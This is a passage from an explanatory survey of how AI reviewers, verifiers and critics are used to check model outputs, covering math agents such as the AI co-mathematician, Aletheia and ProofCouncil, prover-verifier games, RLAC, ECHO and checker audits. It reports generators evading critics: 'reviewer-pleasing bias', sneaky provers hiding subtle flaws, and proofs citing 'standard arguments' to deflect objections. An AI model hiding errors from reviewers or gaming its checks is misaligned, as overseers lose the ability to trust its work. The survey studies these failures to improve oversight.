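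The size of the effect in ordinary RLHF is unknown. Chandna and colleagues think the bugs probably inflated the reported figures significantly, but they have no corrected miss rate. An overseer should not take 24 or 18 points as the amount by which RLHF raises a human reviewer's miss rate. Even without the bugs, the figures would apply only to small models and to evaluators with three or ten minutes.

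### What to check in similar studies

A reader of such a study should first find out what text the reward model received. If a person given the same text can't judge the answer, a high reward is weak evidence of correctness. The published description may not make the inputs clear. The main text of the paper does not mention that the reward model lacked the passage, and the only hint is an appendix table that lists its inputs without one. The distribution of answers is easier to check, and a model that answers "B" almost every time on a two-choice test has probably not learned the task.

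The information and time given to evaluators need the same scrutiny. If evaluators see less than the generator did, they may miss errors only because they lack that information. If they see everything but have three minutes, the miss rate applies to hurried reviewers, and someone with an hour might catch many of the errors they missed. Wen and colleagues did not test how the result would change with more or less capable evaluators.

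Finally, a study like this needs a held-out check of accuracy, and this one had it on both tasks. Without it, the 9.4-point rise in approval under the general reward would have looked like an improvement, and Chandna and colleagues could not have shown that accuracy rose once the model had the full passages.

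## Proofs revised until AI reviewers approve them

A document can be revised until an AI reviewer approves it and still contain the original fault, even if the model that wrote it was never trained against the reviewer. Some of the clearest reports of this come from mathematics. Experts can usually settle whether a proof is right, but checking one may take them days, so several teams now have AI reviewers read proofs first and send them back for revision.

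### How the AI co-mathematician reviews its work

Google DeepMind released one such system, the AI co-mathematician, to a small group of mathematicians in 2026. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace in which the user agrees on goals with a coordinating agent, which assigns each goal to a *workstream*. The agent in charge of a workstream searches the literature, runs code, asks a Gemini model for proofs and writes a report. All the proofs are informal, meaning they are written in ordinary mathematical prose.

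Before a workstream can finish, several AI reviewers check its report for logical errors, wrong references and code output that doesn't match the text. The agent revises the report and resubmits it to the same reviewers until they all approve. If it cannot get their approval, it can escalate the problem to the coordinating agent. The system then marks the workstream as unfinished and warns the user that the report may contain unresolved problems.

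Approval can be much stronger evidence that a report is correct when a workstream can also end in escalation. If it could end only in approval and the agents kept trying, flawed reports would be approved almost as often as correct ones, and the likelihood ratio of approval would be close to 1. If every correct report is approved and half of the reports with an unfixable flaw end in escalation, the ratio is 2. If 90% of those flawed reports end in escalation, it is 10.

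The reviewers' unanimity probably adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all run on Gemini models and are likely to miss some of the same errors.

### Reviewer-pleasing bias

Zheng and colleagues report that the loop sometimes ends in a false consensus, which they call *reviewer-pleasing bias*. When an agent cannot fix a flawed argument, the requirement to satisfy the reviewers can push the agent towards a version whose errors they no longer detect.

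The paper describes the review as a dynamical system in which the reviewers' objections to each draft shape the next, until they have no more objections. The final draft may be a correct proof, or it may contain an error the reviewers can't detect. If the agent can't find a correct proof, the only remaining outcomes are an error the reviewers miss and escalation.

Suppose an agent can prove a bound in every case but one, and a reviewer objects to the missing case. The agent might cite a general theorem whose conditions don't quite hold there, or spread the weak step over three lemmas that each look nearly routine. Either change removes the sentence the reviewer objected to, but it also makes the gap harder for a person to find. Zheng and colleagues warn that people struggle with such arguments too.

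They call the behaviour "relatively rare" but give no rate, and the phrase could mean rare among all reports or rare among those with an unfixable flaw. Suppose 10 of 100 reports have an unfixable flaw and the reviewers end up approving 4 of those 10. False consensus then occurs in 4% of all reports, but the miss rate, which an overseer needs to know, is 40%.

The loop can also fail by never ending. The reviewers and author keep disagreeing, and over many rounds the reasoning often degrades into fabrication, which users call a "death spiral". Zheng and colleagues mention "various mechanisms" to counter this but don't describe them, and they say the underlying disagreement between models remains. Early users have learned to recognize when a workstream is in this state and to trust its output less.

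Other, more concrete countermeasures include margin notes that show where a claim came from and highlight passages on which the review stalled. The system also keeps a record of failed attempts and presents each report as a working document, because mathematicians tend to take good typesetting as a sign of rigour. Most of these measures help only while a dispute is visible. After a false consensus, there is no stalled passage to highlight. The version history is more useful then, because a user can find the reviewers' objections to earlier drafts and check whether the later text answers them.

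### What the reviewers contributed

The full system does much better than the model it runs on. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested it on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers, without showing the developers the problems. The system solved 23 of 48, or 48%, a record at the time. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%.

Review accounts for an unknown part of that gain. The co-mathematician could work on a problem for up to 48 hours with no limit on model calls, and it had its own search and coding tools. Epoch normally tests models in a simpler setup with a cap on tokens. Zheng and colleagues credit the gain to the combination of parallel workstreams, enforced review and better tools, and report no run without review. The benchmark marks only the final answer. It would be useful to know how many of the 25 wrong or missing answers came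 with a report that every reviewer had approved.

There is better evidence that the reviewers' *objections* are useful. On a combinatorics problem from an internal benchmark, the reviewers pointed out several logical errors similar to ones other models had made, and the agents corrected them.

In one case, the mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the system a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. Mathematicians can describe a group by a list of generators and a list of relations that the generators obey. The question was whether every finite group has such a description in which removing any one relation would make the group infinite. The system started one workstream to prove the claim and another to disprove it.

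An agent had been looking for counterexamples to the claim when a reviewer suggested a way to prove it. The first "proof" was marked incorrect because a reviewer had found a gap. Lackenby thought the strategy was very clever, and when he read the reviewer's criticism, he realized he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof, which he generalized. A final AI review found two minor problems.

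Lackenby could check the objection and act on it. If the agents had reworked the draft until the reviewer stopped objecting, without closing the gap, he would have had no objection to direct him to the one place that needed his help. The system's users also don't treat approval as final. In another case, an AI reviewer accepted proofs of two conjectures about Stirling coefficients, and mathematicians were still checking them in detail when the paper appeared.

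### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Zheng and colleagues don't count how many approved arguments are wrong, but such a count exists for Aletheia, another Google DeepMind system. Aletheia is a mathematics agent with a built-in verifier that checks proofs written in ordinary language. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran it on the 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database still listed as open, as described in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). The verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians then graded them.

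| Experts' verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct as intended, but already solved in the literature | 9 |
| Correct as intended and apparently new | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 12 |

Leaving out the ambiguous answers, 68.5% of those that passed were flawed and only 6.5% solved the problem that Erdős meant.

Most of the error rate comes from how rarely Aletheia was correct. Assuming the verifier rejected no correct answers, Aletheia produced 63 correct answers and about 625 flawed ones. The verifier passed 137 of the flawed ones, a miss rate of 22%, which is about as good as CriticGPT's on planted bugs. A correct answer was therefore about 4.6 times as likely to pass as a flawed one, and passing raised the chance that an answer was correct from 9% to 31.5%. If half of Aletheia's answers had been correct, only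 18% of those the same verifier passed would have been flawed.

The assumption about rejected answers hardly changes the miss rate. If the verifier also rejected 63 correct answers, the miss rate would be 24%, but the likelihood ratio would fall to about 2.

Evasion could still explain part of the 22% miss rate. Suppose that reworking answers to satisfy the verifier had doubled the rate from 11%. Without that effect, half as many flawed answers would have passed, but 52% of the passing answers would still have been flawed, mainly because correct answers were rare. Repeated attempts alone could also produce a rate near 22%. If the verifier missed 5% of flawed drafts, it would pass at least one of five independent flawed drafts 23% of the time.

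The counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. To measure evasion, a team would have experts grade both the first drafts and the final versions, and compare the verifier's miss rate on the two sets.

The 50 correct answers to unintended questions are a different kind of failure. Some problem statements contained subtle mistakes. More often, Aletheia had not received the database's conventions and read a technical term in a valid but unintended sense. Many of these readings made the problem trivial, which probably explains why answers to unintended questions make up 79% of the technically correct answers.

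Even the experts did not always agree on whether an answer was correct. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051, which justified an important step by citing "standard comparison theorems". Four accepted this as standard and one marked the answer incorrect. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the paper uses an answer from a different run. Novelty was even harder to establish. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as people found earlier solutions in the literature.

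### ProofCouncil and its fresh critic

A reviewer that has followed a proof through many drafts may become easier to satisfy. ProofCouncil, an open-source agent, has a safeguard against this. A test of the agent included independent verdicts from human referees.

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger et al., 2026) uses the same model, GPT-5.5 Pro, as author and critic. The author writes a proof and revises it in response to the critic's comments. It can also consult a "council" of other models or ask an agent to run computations. The critic usually remembers earlier rounds, but the system clears its memory every third round. If a critic with memory accepts the proof, a *fresh critic* with no history audits it. The system returns the proof as a solution only if the fresh critic also accepts it and the author considers it complete.

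The test came from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians pose research problems with unpublished solutions. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten problems to four AI systems and recruited 30 experts to referee the 39 resulting submissions. At least two referees read each submission without knowing which system had written it. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

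The referees passed ProofCouncil's submissions for six problems, more than for any other system. They rejected two others and asked for major revisions to a third. Technical errors prevented ProofCouncil from submitting anything for the tenth problem. A single query to GPT-5.5 Pro produced passing answers to four of the same nine problems and cost about $12 per problem, compared with about $350 for ProofCouncil. As with the co-mathematician, the review loop was only one of several additions.

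The nine problems include three instructive cases:

- On a problem about von Neumann algebras, the critic with memory accepted drafts in seven different rounds, and a fresh critic rejected every one. The referees also found the proof incomplete.
- On a problem about matroids, a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected. It depended on a technical claim that the cited papers did not establish.
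- On a problem in discrete probability, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, but the referees passed it with minor revisions.

Schmitt and colleagues name only the last two as notable failures of the critic. If its final verdict was right on the other seven problems, it accepted five of the six passing proofs and one of the other three, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Nine problems are far too few to make this figure reliable.

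The von Neumann case is the best evidence here that a reviewer's history matters, because the two critics were the same model. The critic with memory may have been anchored by its earlier comments, or the author may have revised the proof to suit those specific comments. Either way, its seven approvals were weaker evidence about the proof than one rejection from a critic reading the proof for the first time.

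A fresh critic's approval also loses value if the system keeps calling new critics until one accepts. In the von Neumann case, all seven fresh critics rejected the proof, so the gap was probably easy for a fresh reader to see.

Clearing the critic's memory doesn't help with errors the model would miss on any reading. Schmitt and colleagues later gave the flawed matroid proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again. It partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After it was shown the human solution, it recommended major revisions, and after it was given the referees' reports, its review said the central claim was unproved. The model needed outside information to judge how serious the fault was.

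Referees noticed a related pattern in submissions from several systems. The proofs often covered routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. A review loop could well encourage this, since a citation is an easy way to answer an objection. But the pattern is weak evidence of evasion, because the four systems included GPT-5.5 Pro on a single query, and Abouzaid and colleagues describe the pattern as a general tendency of the AI solutions.

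The referees' reports can now be used to test other AI reviewers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a benchmark from 16 of the submissions, 13 flawed and 3 correct. With so few correct proofs, the benchmark can give some indication of miss rates but very little of false alarm rates.

ProofCouncil's approvals held up better on another set of problems that researchers submitted from their own work. Experts reviewed its output on 21 of these and judged five solutions complete and two promising but not yet verified. Most of the rest contained only partial progress or none. Experts found no mathematically false outputs among those that claimed to solve the stated problem, although two outputs solved an easier version. Schmitt and colleagues used feedback from early runs to improve the system for later ones, so this was not a clean test. The record is still far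 better than Aletheia's, though the models were newer, the problems were different, and ProofCouncil could report partial progress when it had no proof.

### What the last review covered

A loop may also end with a review narrower than the first. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), a mathematics book with a companion of computer-checked proofs, has a published record of one such loop. A Claude model had written the companion's text, and a GPT model reviewed its references to the book. The first review failed the work, with seven major findings. The second failed it again because two corrections were missing from some of the places that needed them. The third passed it with one minor note.

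The first review included broad mechanical checks and covered a sample of the references, and the two later reviews covered only the corrections. The final pass is therefore good evidence that the author fixed the reported faults, but not that the references outside the sample are sound. Seven major findings in a sample are a reason to expect more elsewhere. Readers can see these limits because the author kept all three reports, whereas the word "pass" alone would not have shown them.

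### An author and its simulated peers

In some revision loops, the same agent writes the paper and acts as its reviewers. Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, on a problem from programming-language theory. Isabelle is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. When Isabelle prints a formula, it adds notes about the symbols' types so that it can read the formula back correctly. The task was to prove that an existing algorithm adds enough notes (*completeness*) and no unnecessary ones (*minimality*).

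The agent wrote informal proofs in four rounds, and a human reviewed them after each. From the second round on, the agent had to review its own paper and then simulate a peer review before submitting it. These internal reviews found real problems, including a misused assumption and missing lemmas. But the agent and its simulated peers soon agreed that the paper was fit to publish, while the human reviewer kept finding wrong assumptions, faulty definitions and a few logical errors.

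The study doesn't show that revision made the errors harder to detect, because nobody compared the simulated reviewers' miss rates on earlier and later drafts. A simpler explanation is that a model reviewing a proof misses the same errors it missed when writing it. The process was still useful, since the agent's proofs were good enough to formalize and its paper cost $70 and took a day of human review, while an expert needed about five days to write a separate version.

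### What formal checking removes

Kappelmann and colleagues next had an agent translate both papers into Isabelle's formal language. Isabelle accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. Its miss rate for a given formal statement is therefore practically zero, and more persuasive wording doesn't help a flawed proof pass. An agent can try a thousand times without making the eventual acceptance less reliable, just as a longer search did no harm when the checker ran the candidate programs.

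Isabelle accepted the translation of the agent's paper. Human reviewers then compared the formal statements with the paper and found that several did not match:

- The agent had proved completeness and minimality for an abstract setting but had not applied them to the algorithm's actual output.
- After it corrected this, the completeness theorem still described the set of notes that the algorithm chose, while the paper's theorem was about the text it produced.
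- The formal version claimed to cover any order of processing the notes but fixed one particular order. This mismatch survived into the final version, although reviewers pointed it out repeatedly.

The translation of the human-written paper had a more dangerous fault. The agent stated assumptions about a function before defining it, so somebody could have substituted a function for which the assumptions were false. That would have created a contradiction, from which one can prove anything. The agent did not exploit the fault and corrected it after review.

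When one agent writes both the statement and the proof, a revision loop can succeed by changing the statement. Even if the statements never change, wrong ones can be overrepresented among those proved. Suppose 90 of 100 formal statements match what the mathematician meant and 10 are accidentally trivial. If the agent proves 20% of the faithful statements and 90% of the trivial ones, Isabelle accepts 18 faithful theorems and 9 trivial ones. A third of the accepted theorems then don't match what the mathematician meant, although every proof is valid. Aletheia's 50 answers to unintended questions would have had the same problem in a formal language.

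As a precaution, a person can write or approve the definitions and statements before the agent starts on the proofs. Kappelmann and colleagues note that other projects have done this. The formal version of the agent's paper ran to 2,071 lines, but a reviewer who trusts Isabelle to check the proofs can concentrate on the definitions and theorem statements, which leaves much less to read.

A problem statement can match its source and still not express the intended problem. The database had copied Erdős problem 75 accurately from one of his papers, and Aletheia solved the problem as written, which was non-trivial. Outside experts then explained that Erdős's formulation was flawed. In ProofCouncil, the critic has a similar limitation because it reads the problem statement the same way the author does. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that catching such misreadings currently takes an expert who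 knows the intended meaning.

Formal checking also cannot establish that a result is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems and that another system, Aristotle, formalized the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant similar to Isabelle. One of the problems, number 397, turned out to match a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

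The label "formalized" may apply to only part of a result. ProofCouncil improved the known bound on a quantity *h*(*n*) in Erdős problem 539. The Lean proof shows that *h*(*n*) grows roughly like the square root of *n*, in the sense that log *h*(*n*)/log *n* tends to 1/2. The sharper bound in the paper, $h(n) \le n^{1/2}\exp(C\sqrt{\log n})$, has only an informal proof, which human experts checked.

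Full formal checking is not yet practical for most research mathematics. Feng and colleagues point out that only a tiny share of the literature exists in Lean, so an agent restricted to formal proofs cannot use most of the theorems a mathematician would cite.

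## Critics that are retrained along with the model they criticize

Most of the critics described so far stayed the same while developers optimized a generator against them, so the generator could keep using any weakness it found. Developers can retrain the critic on the faults it missed. If the critic learns quickly enough, its silence might stay informative however long the generator trains. Whether this works depends heavily on who identifies the missed faults and on which old faults stay in the critic's training data.

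### Prover-verifier games

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test at OpenAI on grade-school math problems with known answers. The paper calls the generator a *prover* and the judge a *verifier*. One language model plays either a *helpful* or a *sneaky* prover, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones that it scores highly. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. It stands in for people checking the work of a more capable system.

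Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier starts again from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the untrained prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, and each earlier round gets an equal share.
2. The prover also starts again from its original weights and trains against the new verifier, on different problems. A solution that scores below the average of its batch earns −1. One that scores above average earns the difference if it fits the prover's role, and loses that amount if it doesn't.

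Only the verifier's training data changes from one round to the next. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a shorter account of the work, explains that once a trick is in that data, it no longer convinces the verifier, so the sneaky prover has to find a different one each round.

The sneaky prover needed more training steps to succeed in later rounds. Sharing weights with the helpful prover might have slowed it down, so the team also trained separate attackers with three different rewards. Within 8,000 steps, none of them beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation, except in the initial round. Two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4 against a smaller verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computation.

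These figures measure how much training an attacker needs to succeed, not the verifier's miss rate. An attacker that fails for 8,000 steps might succeed after 20,000, and Kirchner and colleagues describe their set of attacks as far from complete. An overseer could rely on such a result only for a generator that had trained against the verifier for less time than the failed attackers had.

Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust in later rounds, and the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. The team suspects this is because a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, although poorly chosen settings might also explain the result. If the team is right, retraining the verifier will help least when a model judges its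 own work.

### Whether people benefit from a better verifier

Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a prover only for correct answers had made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable, and contractors made nearly twice as many errors on them. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds, and by the end contractors judged them about as accurately as those from the untrained prover, which had learned from human-written mathematics.

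The sneaky prover showed the opposite trend, with contractors labelling fewer of its solutions correctly as the rounds went on. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while its later ones contained subtler flaws in otherwise sound work. Retraining the verifier had pushed the sneaky prover to hide its errors better, but the contractors had not been retrained. This finding comes from a pilot study that the team calls potentially flawed.

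In another variant, closer to ordinary RLHF, the prover was assigned no role and was rewarded only for a high verifier score. The verifier again generally became harder to exploit over the rounds, but contractors did not get better at judging the solutions accurately. The data come from a pilot with similar problems. A more robust verifier therefore doesn't guarantee that a person's approval of the same outputs becomes more reliable.

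The helpful prover also gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two accuracies as 60% and 80%. Kim and Lee tried to close this gap by training one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their experiments, which used much smaller models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3%. The sneaky rewriter again needed more steps in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people.

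### RLAC: testing one objection at a time

Prover-verifier games need the true answer to every training problem. A biography has no single true answer, but a tool can still check one specific complaint about it. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RLAC*, build their method on this. The name stands for "reinforcement learning with adversarial critic", and each round works as follows:

1. The generator writes several answers to a prompt.
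2. For each answer, the critic names the fault it considers likeliest. In a biography this is one short claim and the sentence that contains it. For a program it is an input on which the program should fail.
3. An external *validator* tests the objection. For biographies, it first confirms that the claim really appears in that sentence, so the critic can't win by inventing a quotation, and then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For programs, it runs the input through both the program and a reference solution and compares the outputs.
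4. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic 0.
5. Both models train on the results by DPO. The generator learns to prefer answers that survived over those that didn't, and the critic learns to prefer objections that the validator upheld.

A single test can replace a complete check because an answer meets all of its requirements exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to break. If *R*(*c*) is 1 when the answer meets requirement *c* and 0 when it doesn't, then

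$$\text{the answer is fully correct} \iff \min_{c} R(c) = 1.$$

The saving depends on a critic that can find the minimum. With a weaker critic, an answer can pass the test and still break a requirement that the critic didn't mention.

RLAC's critic is instructed to raise one objection to every answer, so it is never silent. An objection that the validator rejects is the equivalent of silence.

To test whether retraining the critic mattered, the team repeated the biography experiment with a critic whose weights stayed fixed. The generator was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and each biography had eight sentences.

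| | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share of facts correct | Objections rejected late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% | – |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% | about 81% |
| Retrained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% | about 60% |

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, training against the fixed critic produced biographies with fewer wrong facts and a slightly higher share of correct ones, so some of the critic's objections disappeared because there was less to object to. The generator made fewer errors partly by stating fewer facts, which is a loss of content, but leaving out a false claim removes the error as well as the objection. The results therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that the generator quickly learned to evade the fixed critic.

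By the end, the fixed critic was hardly better than random guessing at finding errors. The facts it flagged as wrong were actually correct about 81% of the time, and a fact picked at random from the fixed-critic biographies would have been correct 82.5% of the time. The retrained critic was clearly better, flagging a correct fact about 60% of the time when chance would have given 81.7%. But the fixed critic may have been nearly as poor at the start, since the team says that early critics often pointed to minor or nonexistent mistakes. In that case, the generator had no need to evade it.

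The programming experiment gives somewhat better evidence of a decline. Over three rounds, the share of the fixed critic's test inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the retrained critic's share stayed above 39%. Fewer bugs in the fixed-critic generator's code probably don't explain the difference, because the generator with the retrained critic did at least as well on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems. It solved 93.3% of them, two problems more than the fixed-critic generator, which solved 92.1%. Before training, the generator solved 91.5%.

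The validator mattered more, because when the team replaced its verdicts on biographies with random ones, the share of correct facts ended at 60.7%, slightly below where it had started. But the biography results are limited because the same fact-checking tool supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so any error it systematically misses would have gone undetected in both. For programs, the benchmarks provided a separate check.

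### ECHO and the critic that falls behind

A critic can lose its usefulness even if the generator gains nothing from its silence. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, studied this with ECHO, a method for training agents in simulated environments such as an online shop. The agent attempts a task and receives a score from an external reward model. The critic sees the attempt and its score and writes eight separate diagnoses. The agent then tries again once with each diagnosis, and the critic earns reward according to how much the score improved. If the score goes from *s*₀ to *s*₁, on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's reward is

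$$\ln\frac{1.1-s_0}{1.1-s_1}.$$

An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore earns more than five times as much as one from 0.10 to 0.15. This rewards the critic for continuing to find the small faults that remain in good attempts.

The team collected failed attempts from early, middle and late in training, had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each, and compared the descriptions. The common causes changed over time, most clearly in the shopping and search environments, though some errors persisted throughout training in the household and science environments.

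The team ran ECHO again with a frozen critic. The table gives the final scores of their smaller agent, which had 4 billion parameters.

| Environment | Ordinary training, no critic | Frozen critic | Retrained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSearch (research questions) | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

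Freezing the critic lowered scores by 8.3 points on average. (The paper gives 9.25, which doesn't match the rows of its table.) In two environments, scores were lower with a frozen critic than with no critic. With the 7-billion-parameter agent, this happened only in SciWorld, where the scores were 72.2 with a frozen critic and 81.2 without one.

These final scores overstate the effect of staleness. The frozen critic was apparently the untrained starting model, so the comparison also includes the ordinary benefit of training a critic for its task. The training curves are better evidence. In WebShop, the run with the frozen critic looked strong early and fell behind later, as one would expect if the critic's advice suited the early mistakes better than the later ones.

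### Stale or evaded

ECHO's agent earned its reward from an external score, so it had no incentive to hide faults from the critic. RLAC's generator had that incentive because it earned reward whenever the critic failed to find a real fault. A critic's miss rate can rise in either case, but an overseer should interpret the rise differently in each.

Suppose a critic misses 10% of coarse faults and 60% of subtle ones, and objects to 10% of correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 400 have a fault, and 320 of those faults are coarse. The critic's miss rate is then 20%. Training could raise it to 50% in two ways:

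| | Coarse faults | Subtle faults | Miss rate | Correct among silent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 320 | 80 | 20% | 87% |
| The critic has become stale | 20 | 80 | 50% | 94% |
| The generator evades the critic | 80 | 320 | 50% | 73% |

In the stale case, the generator has stopped making most of the faults that the critic could catch. Silence is now weaker evidence, with its likelihood ratio down from 4.5 to 1.8, but an output that draws no objection is still more likely to be correct than before because the generator is better. In the evasion case, the generator has replaced coarse faults with subtle ones and has not improved.

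An overseer who knows only the miss rate can't tell these cases apart. Someone has to count the faults with a held-out check to see whether subtle faults have become more common or only make up a larger share of those that remain. One round of retraining on recent faults may be enough to fix a stale critic, but if the generator is rewarded for evasion, training will start pushing it toward the retrained critic's next weakness.

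### A checker that looks worse because the generator improved

Developers also need to know when a critic needs retraining. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that one natural signal, a drop in how well the critic separates successes from failures among the generator's latest outputs, can lead them to replace a perfect checker with a damaged one.

The tasks in this analysis have two requirements, *F* and *M*, and an output succeeds only if it meets both. For example, a mathematics answer might have to be in a box (*F*) and be correct (*M*). A specialized checker scores outputs on *F* alone. The developer audits the checker by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

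Some failures break *F*, and others meet *F* and break only *M*. If *q* is the share of failures that meet *F*, then

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

Here *A*_own is how well the checker ranks successes above outputs that break *F*, and *A*_cross is how well it ranks successes above outputs that meet *F* but break *M*. The checker is only meant to detect the first kind of failure. A perfect checker of *F* has *A*_own = 1. It gives the same score to every output that meets *F*, so *A*_cross = 0.5, and its AUC is 1 − *q*/2.

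As the generator learns to satisfy *F*, almost all of its remaining failures are failures of *M*, and *q* approaches 1. In a simplified engine-design task, the AUC of an exact feasibility oracle fell from 0.833 to 0.515 after the generator was trained. By the formula, *q* rose from about 0.33 to 0.97. The oracle was still exact, but only 3% of the failures were now of the kind it was meant to detect.

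At that point, the audit gives no information about the checker's real ability. With an AUC of 0.515 and *q* = 0.97, *A*_own could be any value from 0 to 1. This happens whenever *q* is at least as large as both the AUC and 1 − AUC.

The audit can favour a worse checker. In the engine task, a learned checker was worse than the oracle at its own job (*A*_own = 0.966) but had learned a little about *M* (*A*_cross = 0.519). It scored 0.532 on the audit, compared with 0.515 for the perfect oracle. The oracle scores higher once *q* exceeds 0.64.

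### How retraining does the damage

A developer who sees the AUC fall may retrain the checker on the generator's latest outputs. This can go wrong in two ways. If the training labels record overall success, the checker learns to mark down outputs that meet *F* but break *M*, and gradually becomes a general predictor of success. If the labels correctly record *F*, the data may still contain almost no violations of *F*, leaving too few examples to keep the checker's decision boundary in place.

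Cieślak and Łubiński tested both with language models that designed software for processing heart recordings. *F* was a hard limit on running time and memory. After the generators had trained, the groups of outputs the team could evaluate from one generator, a Llama model, contained no violations of *F*. The checkers for *F* were still essentially perfect on *F* itself, with an AUC of 1.000.

- **Retraining on overall success** lowered that AUC by 0.09 to 0.12 for small neural networks and by 0.43 to 0.48 for decision-tree models, which left the tree models close to chance. When developers used a retrained checker to filter 16 candidates, the chosen design violated the limit 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points more often.
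- **Retraining on correct labels for *F*** did little harm in three of the four combinations of generator and checker, but cost 0.235 in the fourth.
- **Retraining on correct labels plus an equal number of outputs from the original generator** kept the AUC at 1.000 in every combination.

The added outputs helped because they included violations of *F*. In a test on a text-classification task where only eight such violations remained, adding 80 random examples raised the checker's AUC from 0.545 to 0.550, while adding 80 violations of *F* raised it to 0.606.

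A developer who retrained on overall success whenever the audit score fell by at least 0.05 would have replaced all four checkers, although none needed it. Retraining also did not reliably improve the audit score, which contradicted one of the six preregistered predictions.

The formula holds for any checker that a developer audits in this way, but the evidence of damage comes from small classifiers, and the study did not include a retrained language-model critic. A large model that starts with broad knowledge of code might forget less. Either way, it is safer to test the checker on the kind of failure it is meant to catch. If the current generator no longer makes such failures, the developer has to take them from an archive or plant them deliberately.

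### What the silence of a retrained critic supports

Retraining a critic shifts the optimization pressure to whatever decides whether the critic was right, which is an answer key in prover-verifier games and a fact-checking tool or reference program in RLAC. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) uses only a language-model judge, because creative writing and research reports have no answer key. The judge rates whether a critique found a real weakness, whether the writer followed it and whether that aspect improved. The writer and critic then train in turn. An 8-billion-parameter writer's score on a writing benchmark rose from 72.3 to 76.7, so the critic's advice was apparently useful. But if the judge overlooks a kind of fault, the critic gets no reward for finding it and may learn to stop mentioning it, so the critic's silence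 is no more reliable than the judge.

An overseer can use an independent validator to measure how good the critic is, but the measured quality can still be low. RLAC's biographies averaged nearly five wrong facts each, so probably very few were free of errors. If so, the retrained critic failed to name a real error in about 60% of flawed biographies, and a biography is only about 1.7 times as likely to be entirely correct after the validator rejects the critic's objection as it was before. For the fixed critic, the figure is about 1.2 times.

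The overseer also needs to know whether the critic can still catch faults that the generator used to make. Kirchner and colleagues trained the verifier on data from every earlier round, weighted equally. Kim and Lee also kept every earlier round but doubled the weight with each round, so by round 5 the original outputs would make up only 1/63 of the total weight. RLAC's published algorithm trains the critic on the generator's current outputs. A critic trained that way could lose the ability to catch a fault once the generator stops making it, and the fault could then return without the critic flagging it.

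A clean record may combine verdicts from several versions of the critic. The fifth version may recognize a trick that the first version missed, so the overseer should also run the latest version on old outputs. If the latest version misses faults that earlier versions caught, those versions are worth keeping and running too, with a validator to check their objections.

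## Debate: a critic rewarded for winning the argument

RLAC's critic depends on an external tool that can confirm its objections. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant for questions where no such tool exists. It is a zero-sum game in which a generator defends an answer, a critic attacks it, and a judge who may be weaker than both decides who won.

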